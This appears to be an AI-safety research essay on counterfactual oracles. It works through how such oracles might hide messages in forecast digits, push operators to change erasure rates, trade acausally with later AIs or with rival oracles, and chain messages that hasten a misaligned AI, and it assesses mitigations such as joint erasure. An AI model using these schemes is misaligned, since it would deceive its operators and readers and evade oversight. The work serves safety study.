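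A functional agent, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe her, would instead imagine her decision function changing everywhere it runs. For an oracle, that includes the runs that produced its 99 earlier answers.

In a recent proposal, Heitzig says that if an oracle models its report as caused by its own parameters, it should treat the report in its calculation as an intervention, do(answer = p), not as evidence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) also models the deployment of a prediction as an intervention. Treating the report as an intervention stops it from counting as evidence about other answers from the same parameters. But an oracle could calculate the effects of an intervention correctly and still use updateless reasoning to choose what to report.

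An evidential oracle also omits the message in this example when it sees that nobody controls the quantity, because adding one would give it no further evidence about the present state of the world. An evidential agent refuses to pay in Nesov's case for much the same reason. An updateless oracle adds the message even then, because a policy of adding it in that situation makes it more likely that someone controls the quantity in the first place.

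An updateless oracle could reach this conclusion with an ordinary notion of causation. If all its runs use one stored set of weights, changing the policy in those weights physically changes every later answer. An oracle that counts only physical effects would therefore also favour the message if it chose one policy for all its runs from the prior. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma between copies, where neither player's policy physically affects the other's. With repeated questions, the causal oracle is protected only if it chooses each answer separately and given what it already knows.

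### Why a reward for one episode is not enough

The design also makes the oracle care only about its reward in the current episode. The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* calls an agent "time-limited myopic" if it gives no weight to later reward. In its example, a myopic AI that imitates a human would never give him a simple plan just to make him easier to imitate while he carries it out.

Without this limit, even a causal oracle would have a reason to add a message to today's answer, because the message might bring tomorrow's quantity under control and so improve tomorrow's score. Repetition has a similar effect in the mugging. The LessWrong Wiki reports Yudkowsky's argument that an agent who faces Omega repeatedly should pay, because paying improves her prospects in the next round, and adds that causal decision theory seems to agree. An agent who cared only about the present round would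 not have this reason to pay.

An updateless oracle can benefit from earlier episodes, because its policy in those episodes affected the world in which it answers now. Suppose it is answering question 500 and cares only about its score on that question. It compares a history in which its algorithm added a message to the previous 499 answers with one in which it didn't. Control of the quantity is more likely in the first history, and so is a high score on question 500.

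Rubi and Johannes reach the same conclusion in general terms. They argue that an acausal decision theory can undo the benefits of myopia, since an oracle may accept a slightly worse prediction if doing so indicates that its past and future predictions help it in return. They think this is especially likely when the oracle expects more questions before the first one resolves. With a long prediction horizon, even the first answer could benefit from messages in later answers. Waiting for each question to resolve before asking the next would stop later answers from helping earlier ones, but the 499 earlier answers would still have had their effect.

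An oracle that knew it was answering the first question, and took that into account, would have no earlier messages to benefit from. Whether it reasons this way depends on how it treats uncertainty about its position.

Wiping the oracle's memory between questions would not remove the problem either. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* includes a safeguard against strategies that need a persistent state across queries, which would hinder an oracle that tracked a plan from one answer to the next. But a policy of adding the same message every time needs no memory, because the computation is the same in each run and the people who read the messages carry their effects forward.

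### Changing how often answers go unread

The comparison so far has kept ε fixed. If the oracle could change it, the value of a policy would be ε(π) · E(S | E, π). Because an episode without an erasure always earns zero, the oracle might gain by making erasures more frequent when its expected score on them is positive, or less frequent when it is negative.

The two scoring rules that Armstrong and O'Rourke treat as interchangeable give rewards of opposite sign here. For the share whose unread price would be about 103, give or take 5, an honest forecast scores −25 on average in an erasure under the penalty −(F − o)². With ε at 1%, its expected reward is −0.25, so the oracle has a reason to prevent erasures. Under S_g with g(o) = o², the same forecast scores 103², or 10,609, on average in an erasure, for an expected reward of about 106. The oracle would then have an incentive to make erasures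 as likely as possible. If a worse forecast could raise ε from 1% to 2%, the oracle would accept an error of up to about 73 to do so. These figures follow from the reward formula and are not published results.

The scores in the repeated example are all positive, so the oracle would also favour more erasures. A message that lowered the score for an erased answer from 0.800 to 0.799 would still raise the oracle's expected score if it increased ε from 1% to just over 1.001%.

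A physical random source that the oracle can't reach prevents this within a single episode. Across many episodes, though, the operators choose ε after reading most of the oracle's answers, and they may check more answers if those they read start to look unreliable. A causal oracle that cares about one episode ignores this possibility, but an updateless one can count it among the effects of its policy.

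The builders could reduce the incentive by subtracting the score they expect from an honest answer, so that an erased episode scores about zero on average. This leaves the best answer unchanged when ε is fixed. But they would have to know in advance how well the oracle can forecast each quantity, and any error would again give it a reason to prefer more or fewer erasures. The subtraction also doesn't discourage hidden messages in the repeated case. Subtracting 0.800 from every score gives 0, −0.001 and 0.200, and manipulation still raises the expected score once q exceeds about 0.5%.

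*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle that uses no real draw. Erasures happen only in the planning world, the model that the system uses to choose its answer. The builders set the probability of erasure in that model, so the oracle would gain nothing by making operators check more answers in the real world.

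## Can a later AI reward an oracle for an answer that nobody read?

In the repeated case, a causal oracle that chose each answer separately had no reason to add a hidden message. It can have a reason if a powerful AI takes over before the forecast comes due. Armstrong credits this argument to the LessWrong user cousin_it. The oracle still reasons in the ordinary way, and it is the later AI, which does not exist yet, that reasons unusually.

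### A forecast two days ahead

Suppose that at noon on Monday, people ask a counterfactual oracle to predict the price of a share at noon on Wednesday. The prediction horizon, the time between the answer and the measurement, is two days. On Tuesday, a misaligned AI will appear and take control of almost everything, including the share price, whether or not anyone has read the oracle's answer.

Now suppose the draw produces an erasure. The scoring system stores the forecast until Wednesday, and on Tuesday the AI reads it. If the last few digits contain a message that would have led human readers to launch such an AI on Monday evening, the AI sets the price to match the forecast exactly, which gives the oracle a perfect score. Without the message, the AI leaves the price alone.

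The oracle therefore gains by including the message. But it has to answer before the draw, and with ε at 1%, people read the answer 99 times out of 100 and launch the AI a day early. The oracle earns nothing in those cases, so the outcome doesn't matter to it.

With the scores from the repeated case, the threshold is still about 0.5%. The message is worth including if the chance that an AI arises in time after an erasure and rewards it is higher than that. If the AI also made every forecast without the message score zero, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%. These figures, like the others in this section, are illustrative.

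The safety derivation fails here because its independence premise does not hold. The automatic scorer that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe has to keep a record of the answer until the outcome is known. An AI that takes over before then can read the record and act on it, so the answer can have an ordinary physical effect on the price.

### What has to be true of the later AI

The AI has to arise within the horizon, with enough time left either to take control of the predicted quantity or to break into the scoring system and award the reward directly. It has to find out what the oracle answered. It also has to be willing to give something up in a world where nobody read the answer for the sake of a world where people did.

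The chance that the AI arises in time depends mostly on how far ahead the oracle forecasts. A misaligned AI is much more likely to appear during a ten-year forecast than during a two-day one. cousin_it added that relying on oracles for AI safety research could raise the risk, because the forecast describes a world where people didn't get the oracle's help. This effect is probably negligible when an erasure hides one routine answer among thousands, but it could be large if a safety project needed the hidden answer.

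The strangest premise is that the AI would be willing to reward the oracle. By Tuesday the AI exists and knows that nobody read the forecast. Fixing the share price would use some of its resources and bring it no benefit in the world it occupies. An AI that follows causal or evidential decision theory and takes account of what it knows will leave the price alone.

Dai pointed out that the scheme therefore needs an AI that would pay in a counterfactual mugging, while the oracle only needs to reason causally. The oracle is in the same position as the causal agent whom a stranger promised $2,000 for cooperating.

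### Is paying worth it?

Let c be the cost to the AI of rewarding the oracle after an erasure, and b the benefit to it of an earlier launch when people read the answer. If the message always works, and the oracle includes it only because the AI's policy is to pay, then from before the draw paying is worthwhile when

0.99b > 0.01c

so b only has to exceed about one ninety-ninth of c. For an AI that already controls the economy, holding one share price steady for an afternoon would cost very little. An earlier launch would give it more time in control and less risk that people stop it first. These odds are much better than in Nesov's example, where the two branches are equally likely.

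As with the payer's card, an AI that chooses its policy in advance still has no reason to reward the oracle if it counts only physical effects. The oracle answered before the AI existed, so the AI's policy could not have caused the message, and rewarding the oracle would be a pure loss. To have a reason to reward it, the AI must also treat the oracle's expectation of the AI's policy as depending on that policy.

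The later AI might cheat. Because it moves last, it could benefit from a reputation for paying and then keep the money. LessWrong's page *Acausal trade* answers the general form of this objection by noting that a sufficiently intelligent partner could predict the betrayal too. That demands a lot of an oracle, which would have to predict on Monday how an AI that doesn't yet exist will decide on Tuesday.

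A vague belief that such AIs usually pay wouldn't give this one a reason to pay. The oracle would include the message on the strength of that belief even if this particular AI was going to cheat. Let d be the increase in the probability of the message that comes from the AI's actual policy, and s the probability that the message works when people read it. The condition becomes

0.99 × s × d × b > 0.01c

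If s and d are both 10%, b has to be slightly greater than c. The AI might still reward the oracle, but doing so is no longer a negligible sacrifice.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Who's afraid of acausal trades* makes the related point that updateless reasoning helps agents exploit coordination they already have, but doesn't establish it among agents who had not previously thought about each other. One possible reply is that the later AI is choosing for every AI that reasons as it does, so the oracle only has to understand that type of AI, not the particular one. This makes the oracle's task easier, but it requires the AIs that people actually build to resemble each other in an obscure part of their reasoning, and there is little evidence either way on whether they will.

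### If the AI cannot read the record

The builders can't destroy the record before the measurement, because the scorer would have nothing to compare with the price. Even if they seal the record so that only the scorer can use it, and the AI can't break into the scorer, the AI can still try to work out the answer by running a copy of the oracle on the same question.

Sealing the record raises a causal oracle's threshold for including the message from about 0.5% to 50%. The AI now acts on the copy's answer, which the oracle's present answer can't affect, so the oracle treats the price as fixed. If the AI has set the price to the number containing the message, that number scores 1.000 and the honest forecast, which differs only in its last digits, scores about 0.999. Otherwise, including the message lowers the score from 0.800 to 0.799. The oracle therefore includes the message only if it thinks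 the first case is more likely than not.

A functional oracle gets much less protection. It assumes that the copy will give the same answer as it does, so the oracle's threshold remains about 0.5% if the copy is accurate. Both sides of the bargain now rely on acausal influence, whereas before, only the AI did.

Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, draws a similar distinction between a copy of an agent in the next room, which the agent will interact with after both have chosen, and a copy in another universe, which it never will. He calls only the second case "fully acausal", and reports that a simple method he had for breaking acausal trade works in that case but fails in the first. Sealing the record doesn't make the oracle's bargain fully acausal, because the AI still controls the price that determines the oracle's score.

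Sealing the record also doesn't help if the AI writes the text that the oracle predicts. cousin_it raised the worry about later AIs alongside a proposal of this kind. People would promise that, after an erasure, they would spend a week watching events and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves. The oracle would try to predict that message. If a misaligned AI took over during the week, it could write the message instead. The oracle would honestly predict the AI's text, and people would usually read it. The AI would not need to reward the oracle or know its answer, but it would still need a reason to write for readers in a world other than its own.

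In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe the same danger for predictive models, including language models. They assume the model is myopic, but still consider it highly unsafe to ask what another AI system will write. A malign AI's ordinary writing could be harmful to read, even if that AI had never considered the people who would see the prediction.

The form of the question limits how much such an AI can influence the answer. One forum commenter imagined a misaligned AI with a 1% chance of arising within a month. If the oracle drew one message at random from its forecast, people would read the AI's message about 1% of the time. If they instead asked only whether some line of research had more than a 20% chance of paying off, the AI could decide the result in the 1% of cases where it arises, but that would barely change the overall probability.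 A "yes" would still mean the chance without such an AI is above about 19%, and a "no" would mean it is at most about 21%.

### From one oracle to the next

A later AI can also affect oracles whose forecasts come due before that AI would normally appear. Armstrong calls this a bucket chain. Suppose a misaligned AI will arise on the evening of 10 June without any help, and three oracles each make a two-day forecast. Each oracle has its own erasure draw, and if people read a message, they launch an AI that same evening.

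| Oracle answers at noon on | Quantity measured at noon on | AI that can reward the oracle | Launch if people read its message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 11 June | Arises unaided on the evening of 10 June | Evening of 9 June |
| 8 June | 10 June | Launched on 9 June because of the next oracle's message | Evening of 8 June |
| 7 June | 9 June | Launched on 8 June because of the next oracle's message | Evening of 7 June |

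The 7 June forecast comes due more than a day before the AI would have arisen unaided, so the AI can't reward the oracle that made it. But if the draw hides the 7 June answer, people will probably still read the 8 June answer. That answer contains a message because its own oracle expects a reward from an AI launched on 9 June, and so on up to 10 June. In this way, an AI due on 10 June can arrive on 7 June. cousin_it feared that with enough overlapping forecasts, messages could be passed back from decades ahead.

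The incentive need not weaken with each step. Suppose each message has a 10% chance of producing an AI the same evening, and every such AI is willing to give the reward. After an erasure on 8 June, people read the answer of 9 June with probability 0.99, so the 8 June oracle has a 9.9% chance of its reward. The 7 June oracle has the same chance, because its reward requires only one message to succeed, that of 8 June. These chances are far above the 0.5% threshold. If the three messages succeed independently, the chance that at least one of them produces an AI by the evening of 9 June is about 27%.

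The oracles have to understand one another for this to work. If the 8 June oracle is too simple to foresee its reward, it leaves the message out, and the 7 June oracle has nothing to gain from adding one. The same would happen if there were a date that no forecast spanned.

### How far the limits help

The chain has to happen quickly, because an earlier oracle's reward depends only on what happens before its own forecast comes due. People have to read the message, act on it and launch a system that can seize control of the quantity being forecast, all within the overlap between two forecasts. A message that only makes a misaligned AI more likely some day isn't enough. Such speed is hard to believe if forecasts look two days ahead, but less so if they look several years ahead, and people might well want forecasts that long.

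Armstrong also says that the chain can hasten a misaligned AI but not create one, since some AI has to arise in a world where every oracle is honest. This is less reassuring when the AI's arrival is uncertain. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one will arise within the horizon and reward the oracle. That is enough for the oracle to include the message, and people will read it in worlds where no AI was on its way. If the message works 10% of the time, the chance of a misaligned AI by the end of the horizon rises from 5% to 14.5% when people read the answer. In about two thirds of the cases where one appears, it would not have appeared by then without the message. The incentive disappears only if the chance of a willing AI is below the oracle's threshold, and even a small chance may be above it.

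A reader of Armstrong's argument suggested that rival AIs might provide some protection, because they would compete for the oracle's help, turning their offers into noise. Suppose AI X has a 6% chance of arising after an erasure and AI Y has a 2% chance. They never arise together, and each wants a message that leads to its own launch. The oracle's expected score in an erasure depends on how each AI treats answers that don't favour it.

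| What the AIs do | Honest answer | Message for X | Message for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rewards its own message and ignores other answers | 0.800 | 0.811 | 0.803 |
| Each also ruins forecasts that carry its rival's message | 0.800 | 0.795 | 0.755 |
| As in the row above, but X ruins honest forecasts too | 0.752 | 0.795 | 0.755 |

Competition alone doesn't make the oracle honest. In the first row, the oracle helps X, the likelier of the two AIs. In the second row, where each AI is prepared to spoil the other's bargain, the oracle does best by answering honestly, but X can win it back by punishing honest answers as well. The suggestion works better when there are many rivals and none is much likelier than the rest.

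Armstrong raises a less favourable possibility, in which some of the possible later AIs are friendly and only the unfriendly ones are willing to reward the oracle. A friendly AI could spoil the forecasts that carry an unfriendly AI's message, but it would be acting after an erasure. Nobody in its own world would have read the message, so nobody there would need protection from it.

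## What happens when several oracles have separate erasure events?

The safety derivation covers one oracle with one random draw. Suppose instead that two laboratories run counterfactual oracles, O₁ and O₂, each with its own draw. When an erasure hides O₁'s answer, people will most likely still read O₂'s. O₁ therefore earns nearly all its reward in a world that O₂ has influenced, and vice versa. The oracles can then drift into self-fulfilling predictions that neither intended, and they can also make a deal at their users' expense.

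### Two forecasts of the same profit

Suppose both laboratories ask about the company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation. The company makes 6 if nobody reads a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6o if people read the forecast o. The two-oracle figures below are this report's own extension of their model.

If O₂ reports 6 and people read it, the company makes 7.8. O₁ should therefore report 7.8, because the company will make that much if O₁'s own answer stays hidden. But if people read 7.8, the company makes 8.88, so O₂ should report 8.88. O₁'s next reply is 9.528. Each reply closes 40% of the remaining gap to 10.5, the self-fulfilling value.

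Occasionally the draws hide both answers, and the profit is 6 after all. With ε at 1% for both oracles, the forecast at which neither has a reason to change satisfies

o = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o) + 0.01 × 6

so o is about 10.39. Making erasures more common helps very slowly. If the laboratories hid half of all answers, both oracles would report about 7.29, and if they hid 90%, about 6.19.

Rubi and Johannes illustrate the same problem with an example in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts on the assumption that people will see the other's answer but not its own. The only pairs of forecasts that neither oracle would revise are self-fulfilling. They add that losing one member has little effect on a group of oracles, so hiding one answer at a time barely changes what the group predicts.

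Every step of the safety derivation still holds. After an erasure, O₁'s answer has no effect on the profit, and 10.39 is O₁'s honest estimate of E(F | E₁), the expected profit if O₁'s answer goes unread. But that is no longer the expected profit in a world without forecasts. The derivation shows that O₁ has no reason to push the profit up, and this remains true even though the two oracles together have pushed it up by more than four.

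The oracles also don't need to model each other. If each were a simple network that learned only from its own erased episodes, as in the simulation, O₁'s training data would contain profits that O₂'s current forecast had already raised. Both networks' forecasts would rise together. At a forecast of 10.39, their mean squared error on scored episodes would be only about 0.19, nearly all of it from the rare double erasures, so builders who watched that error might think the training had worked.

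Rubi and Johannes also consider oracles that each predict a world in which that oracle does not exist. With n of them, each predicts a world containing n − 1 others, so its answer is n steps along the same sequence. If people react to a shared forecast as they would to a single one, two such oracles would each report 7.8 for this company, four would each report 9.528, and ten about 10.45.

### Asking again after an erasure

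A single laboratory can create the same problem by asking a second oracle when the draw hides the first one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this. If O₁ predicts that its operators will ask O₂ the same question after an erasure, it will report E(F | E₁), which may reflect the effects of people reading O₂'s answer. The operators want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value if neither oracle has influenced anything.

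For the company, suppose O₂ answers only after O₁'s answer has disappeared and the operators ask nobody else. O₂ reports 6. People read that 99% of the time, so after an erasure of O₁'s answer the expected profit is

0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 = 7.782

and O₁ reports about 7.78. The operators rarely need the second oracle, but the plan to use it distorts the answer that they usually read. If they intend to keep asking identical oracles until they can read an answer, somebody's forecast always reaches the public and every oracle reports 10.5.

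A reader of *Oracle paper* asked whether the oracle could assume that all its future answers would also go unread, so that users could safely ask again. Armstrong replied that the probability of n erasures in a row is εⁿ, and that by then the user would probably be behaving in very frustrated ways. If ε is 1%, three erasures in a row happen one time in a million. The oracle would base every answer on that strange world. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid repeat questions.

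Such a rule binds only the people who agree to it. Rubi and Johannes describe an oracle that predicts a world in which it doesn't exist. Being asked an important question is strong evidence that people want an oracle's opinion, so the oracle predicts that they will build another one and ask that instead. The new oracle reasons the same way, and the predictions pass back along the chain until they settle on a self-fulfilling value. The original oracle then reports that value even though no other oracle has ever existed.

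Asking several oracles the same question does no harm when the honest answer would come true even if people read it. Suppose a bank will stay solvent unless people read a forecast of its failure and rush to withdraw their money. The last oracle asked predicts solvency, people read this, and the bank stays solvent. An earlier oracle that foresees this also predicts solvency.

### Which self-fulfilling forecast?

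The bank is less safe if the two oracles answer at the same time. If O₁ expects O₂ to predict solvency, it predicts solvency. If it expects O₂ to predict failure, it expects people to read that prediction and start a run, so it predicts failure with 99% confidence. Both pairs of forecasts are stable, and each oracle reports its honest estimate in either case. Which pair occurs depends on what the oracles expect of each other, which the builders have not specified.

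A commenter on Armstrong's work described a much worse pair, in which one oracle forecasts share prices and the other forecasts crop yields. Each simulates a world in which it stays silent, and neither plans nor bargains. Suppose both produce forecasts that encode the program of the same dangerous AI. If people read the share forecast and run the program, the AI makes crop yields match the crop forecast. The crop oracle has correctly predicted what would happen if it stayed silent. If people read the crop forecast instead, the AI controls share prices, and the share oracle is correct for the same reason.

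The commenter concluded that neither causal reasoning nor concern for a single episode would prevent this, which seems right, because neither oracle has the result as its goal. But the example shows only that such a pair of forecasts would be consistent, not how two oracles would arrive at it. If each begins with an ordinary forecast and adjusts to the other's, as with the company, there is no obvious path from crop yields to an AI program. The danger is greater if the oracles search widely for forecasts that agree with each other. Rubi and Johannes warn that a group of oracles does put search power into finding self-fulfilling forecasts, although they don't show that it would find one of this kind.

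### A deal between two oracles

Oracles that do want reward have a reason to look for such an outcome, and Armstrong described how two of them could bring it about. O₁ adds a message to its answer that leads its readers to build an AI, and that AI rewards O₂ in the episodes where O₂'s answer went unread. O₂ does the same for O₁. Neither oracle earns anything when people read its own answer, so sending the message doesn't reduce its reward, and the other oracle's message increases its reward when its own answer goes unread.

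The deal requires fewer assumptions than the bucket chain did. Armstrong later added to his account of the chain that oracles that can trade with each other could produce a misaligned AI directly, even if none would otherwise have arisen. O₁ can also specify in its message an AI that rewards O₂, so the AI doesn't have to reach that policy through its own updateless reasoning.

In Armstrong's model, E₁ and E₂ are the erasure events, with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂. Each oracle chooses between an honest answer x and a manipulative answer y. The draws leave four cases:

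- If people read both answers, neither oracle earns anything.
- If the draws hide both answers, no AI results, and x earns the most.
- If people read O₁'s answer but not O₂'s, and O₁ gave y, an AI takes control and ensures that y is the best answer for O₂.
- If people read O₂'s answer but not O₁'s, and O₂ gave y, the same happens in O₁'s favour.

To see when the deal benefits O₁, consider only the episodes in which an erasure hides its answer. Its own erasure probability then drops out, as in the earlier calculations. Let A be O₁'s expected reward if people read O₂'s answer, and B its expected reward if O₂'s answer is hidden too. A depends on what both oracles do. B depends only on O₁'s answer, because nobody has read O₂'s. The deal beats mutual honesty for O₁ when

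(1 − ε₂) × A(y, y) + ε₂ × B(y) > (1 − ε₂) × A(x, x) + ε₂ × B(x)

Moving the B terms to the right and dividing by 1 − ε₂ gives

A(y, y) − A(x, x) > [ε₂ / (1 − ε₂)] × [B(x) − B(y)]

The left side is what O₁ gains from the deal when people read O₂'s answer. The right side is what O₁ loses in a double erasure, multiplied by the odds that O₂'s answer is hidden, which are 1/99 at an erasure probability of 1%. The condition for O₂ is the same with the labels swapped. Armstrong expects the condition usually to hold because these odds are small when erasures are rare.

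The illustrative scores from the earlier sections easily satisfy this condition. The gain is 1.000 − 0.800 = 0.200, and the weighted loss is (0.800 − 0.799)/99, or about 0.00001. To make the deal unattractive to O₁, the builders of O₂ would have to hide more than 99.5% of its answers.

The condition can fail if the manipulative answer is badly wrong in a double erasure. In the share example, the price would end the week at about 103, give or take 5, but would fall to exactly zero if lenders read a forecast of zero. Two oracles could both predict zero, each bringing down the company for the other without any other AI. Under the squared-error penalty, each would avoid an expected loss of 25 when people read the other's forecast. But in a double erasure, a forecast of zero would add about 10,609 to the loss compared with an honest one. When ε is 1%, the weighted loss is about 107, so both oracles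 do better by being honest. The deal becomes worthwhile only if ε is below about 0.24%, and more deals of this kind become worthwhile as erasures get rarer.

### A coordination problem

The deal also depends on what happens to an oracle that stays honest while the other manipulates. Suppose the AI makes the honest oracle's forecast worthless, so that it scores 0. If ε is 1% for both oracles and messages always work, the expected scores in an erased episode are as follows, with O₁'s score first in each cell.

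| | O₂ answers honestly (x) | O₂ adds a message (y) |
|---|---|---|
| **O₁ answers honestly (x)** | 0.800, 0.800 | 0.008, 0.799 |
| **O₁ adds a message (y)** | 0.799, 0.008 | 0.998, 0.998 |

The 0.998 is 0.99 × 1.000 + 0.01 × 0.799. The 0.008 comes from double erasures, the only cases in which O₁'s honest forecast still scores 0.800 when O₂ manipulates.

The table has two equilibria, which are pairs of choices where neither oracle gains by changing its own choice alone. If both oracles are honest, either one would lower its score from 0.800 to 0.799 by adding a message. If both add messages, either one would lower its score from 0.998 to 0.008 by switching to honesty.

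Armstrong uses prisoner's dilemma terms, calling the honest pair "defection" and the manipulative pair mutual cooperation. But the deal is a coordination problem, because honesty is best only if the other oracle is honest too, whereas defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is best whatever the other player does. This is a problem for builders who rely on causal reasoning, because a causal oracle has no reason to leave the manipulative equilibrium once it expects the other oracle to manipulate.

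The oracles would face a true dilemma if the AI rewarded the other oracle regardless of what that oracle had said. O₁'s message would then lower O₁'s score by up to 0.001 and help only O₂, so a causal oracle would always leave it out. Two functional oracles running the same algorithm would still both add it, because each compares 0.998 with 0.800. The AI turns the dilemma into a coordination problem by rewarding only an oracle that added a message. To do this, it has to learn the hidden answer, which is in the scorer's record.

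The honest equilibrium is also fragile. Let p be the probability that O₂ adds a message and s the probability that the message works when people read it. A causal O₁ gains by adding its own message when

p × s > about 0.1%

If messages always work, O₁ will be honest only if it is more than 99.9% sure that O₂ will be. If they work 1% of the time, a 10% suspicion is enough to make O₁ dishonest. If the AI left honest forecasts alone instead of ruining them, the threshold for p × s would rise to about 0.5%. Armstrong writes that two causal oracles will not trade with each other, but on these figures they could still both add messages because each suspects the other.

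### How one oracle can commit the other

Armstrong's main argument against relying on causal reasoning involves a causal oracle, O₁, and a functional oracle, O₂, that know each other's code. Another organisation may run O₂ with less security or a different design. Armstrong doesn't assume that O₁'s builders control O₂, because builders who controlled every oracle would have simpler remedies.

Before O₁ decides, O₂ commits to y. O₁ works this out from O₂'s code. O₁'s choice can't alter O₂'s answer, so O₁ compares its expected scores, 0.998 for y and 0.008 for x, and chooses y. The commitment raises O₂'s expected score from 0.800 to 0.998. If O₁ had ignored the commitment, O₂ would have lost only 0.001.

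O₂ doesn't have to act first, as long as O₁ foresees that O₂'s decision theory will lead it to answer y whatever O₁ does. A causal O₂ that expected O₁ to be honest would not answer y, because it would treat O₁'s honesty as fixed and avoid the small loss from sending the message. A functional O₂ takes into account that O₁'s answer depends on a prediction of O₂'s decision. O₁ gives in because O₂ would answer y even if O₁ stayed honest, in which case O₂ would lose 0.001 and gain nothing.

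This resembles extortion, because O₁ adds a message to avoid the score of 0.008 it would get by refusing. Armstrong thinks it is closer to trade, because both oracles end up better off than if both had been honest. Only the people who read the answers lose. The distinction matters because an agent designed to resist threats but accept mutually beneficial offers would accept this one, so making O₁ functional would not help either.

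The argument shows that O₁'s own decision theory doesn't guarantee its honesty. O₂ need not be a functional agent to put O₁ in this position, because O₁ responds to what it expects O₂ to say, whatever the reason. An ordinary program that always added the message would have the same effect, as would an O₂ whose builders had trained it badly.

### What acausal reasoning adds

Both equilibria are stable for causal oracles, so acausal reasoning mainly lets oracles choose between them without communicating. Two causal oracles that begin by trusting each other stay honest. Each can see that both would score 0.998 if both added messages, but neither can bring that about because each takes the other's answer as given.

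Two oracles that run the same functional algorithm consider only the outcomes in which they act alike. Each compares 0.800 for honesty with 0.998 for manipulation and adds the message. They don't have to exchange signals, inspect each other's answers, or start out suspicious of each other.

A weaker connection may be enough. An evidential oracle only needs its output to be evidence of the other oracles' outputs, as in the earlier example of oracles that free one another. Suppose O₁ thinks that O₂ will certainly be honest if O₁ is honest, but will add a message with probability p if O₁ adds one. With the table's values, if messages always work, O₁ gains by adding a message when p exceeds about 0.5%.

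That figure makes the deal look easier than it is. Two laboratories' oracles may give similar forecasts because they trained on similar data, yet decide whether to add a message by quite different procedures. An evidential oracle could act on the correlation anyway, but an oracle that counts only shared computation would need a reason to think that O₂'s choice depends on the same computation as its own.

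The oracles are also in the same world after they answer, so the AI that O₁'s readers build can affect O₂'s reward. Armstrong distinguished between a copy in the next room and a copy in another universe, and the oracles' deal is like the next-room case. The AI can check what each oracle did, which makes the deal easier to enforce.

### Can the message work in time?

As with the bucket chain, the most obvious obstacle is speed, because the AI has to take control of O₂'s quantity before O₂'s forecast comes due. In a discussion of Armstrong's argument, one commenter imagined an oracle using tomorrow's weather forecast to help other oracles in this way. The reply was that an AI is unlikely to be produced that quickly, at least at first.

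The commenter then pointed out that an AI may be unnecessary, since a sufficiently persuasive argument could get the people who read it to reward the oracles. They would rerun the other oracle's program to find out what it had predicted, then tell its scoring system that the prediction had come true. This might take an afternoon, but they would need access to the other oracle and its scoring system, which is plausible within one laboratory and much less so between rivals.

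The message would also have to be short. Armstrong suggests that the oracles could put it in the least significant part of their output. Three spare digits carry about ten bits, and a one-megabyte program contains eight million, so sending such a program would take about 800,000 forecasts. A ten-bit message could only prompt people to do something they were already able to do.

Several short answers could combine into one long message. Armstrong and O'Rourke raise this problem for their low-bandwidth oracle, which has no erasures and must choose from a list of safe answers. Suppose its builders trust any answer of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for five bits each, but the pair of answers can be dangerous even if each is safe alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore consider several such oracles safe only if the builders can settle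 one oracle's reward before they run the next. Otherwise even causal oracles might cooperate, because their combined answers could create an AI that rewards all of them in the same world where people read those answers.

Counterfactual oracles can't simply split a message among themselves. O₁ benefits only when its own answer is hidden, so its part would be missing from any message that helped it. If a dangerous message took ten short answers, the group would need at least eleven oracles and a way to reconstruct the message from any ten answers. If each answer had a 1% chance of being erased, then when one was erased, the other ten would all be readable about 90% of the time. This is possible but requires much more coordination than having two oracles each write a complete message.

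When each oracle can write a complete message, having more oracles makes the deal more attractive. Suppose a message works 10% of the time when people read it. With one other oracle, O₁ has a 9.9% chance that an AI will arise to reward it. With ten others whose messages succeed independently, the chance is about 65%.

### Can the oracles model each other?

Armstrong assumes that O₁ and O₂ know each other's code. Rival laboratories are unlikely to publish their weights, and an oracle that knows only that another oracle exists has to guess how the other one reasons. Because the thresholds are low, a rough guess may be enough to make sending a message worthwhile, but the oracle would still have to know what kind of message would lead to an AI that rewarded it.

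Even if the oracles know each other's code completely, they can't predict each other by simulation alone. If O₁ runs a copy of O₂, that copy has to run a copy of O₁, and so on without end, so the oracles have to stop somewhere. Suppose they stop by assuming that the innermost copy answers honestly. In the company example, each reply still moves the forecast closer to 10.5. In the deal, the best reply to honesty is honesty, so every layer stays honest. Mutual prediction therefore distorts forecasts whatever the oracles assume at the start, whereas causal oracles reach the deal only if they begin with enough suspicion or one of them has committed itself.

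Functional oracles can avoid the regress if they recognise that they run the same algorithm, because then neither needs to simulate the other. If their algorithms differ, they may have several possible deals and no way to agree on one. Armstrong allows for this exception when he says that two functional oracles would be willing to trade.

Building only one oracle doesn't remove the incentive unless that oracle knows it is the only one. If it thinks there might be others, it can add a message that leads to an AI which searches for them and rewards those that would have done the same. The probability p then includes the chance that another oracle exists. If messages work 10% of the time and the oracle's only reason to add one is the link between its choice and the other's, it would do so if p were above about 5%. Even if it were wrong about the others and never received any reward, people would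 still read its message 99 times out of 100.

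## Can a different erasure scheme close these routes?

In each of these routes, the oracle can gain something in the world where its own answer is hidden, either because people there still read other answers or because an AI takes over before the oracle's answer is scored. Builders can try to change that world without changing how the oracle reasons.

### One draw for every oracle

Armstrong proposed breaking the bucket chain with joint erasure. An oracle would earn reward only when its own answer is hidden, along with the answers of all oracles that publish within its prediction horizon. When it is scored, therefore, no other oracle's message reaches a reader during that period.

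If each oracle's erasure is drawn independently, scoring answers only when all of them are hidden makes scored answers very rare. If three oracles each have an erasure probability of 1%, all three answers are hidden one time in a million. A group that asked each oracle one question a day would wait about 2,700 years, on average, for a scored answer. To bring joint erasures back to 1%, each laboratory would have to hide about 22% of its answers, or 63% if there were ten oracles.

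A single draw that governs all the oracles avoids this drawback. The chance of a scored answer stays at 1%, and people never read one answer without the other. Either they read both and neither oracle earns anything, or both are hidden and nobody builds an AI. Adding a message then lowers an oracle's score from 0.800 to 0.799 whatever the other oracle does. For Armstrong and O'Rourke's company, the forecast falls from about 10.39 back to 6.

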